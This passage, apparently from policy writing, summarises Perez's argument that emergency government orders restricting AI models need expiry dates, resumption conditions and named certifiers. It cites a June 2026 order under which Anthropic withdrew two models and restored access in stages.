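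Perez found no instrument that specifies who may authorise a system's return to service or what evidence they need. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It then trained a filter against the weakness that had prompted the order, and the government checked the filter. Anthropic restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July. No statute required these steps. Perez proposes that every emergency order expire after a short period unless renewed, set the conditions for resuming service, and name who may certify that the developer has met them.
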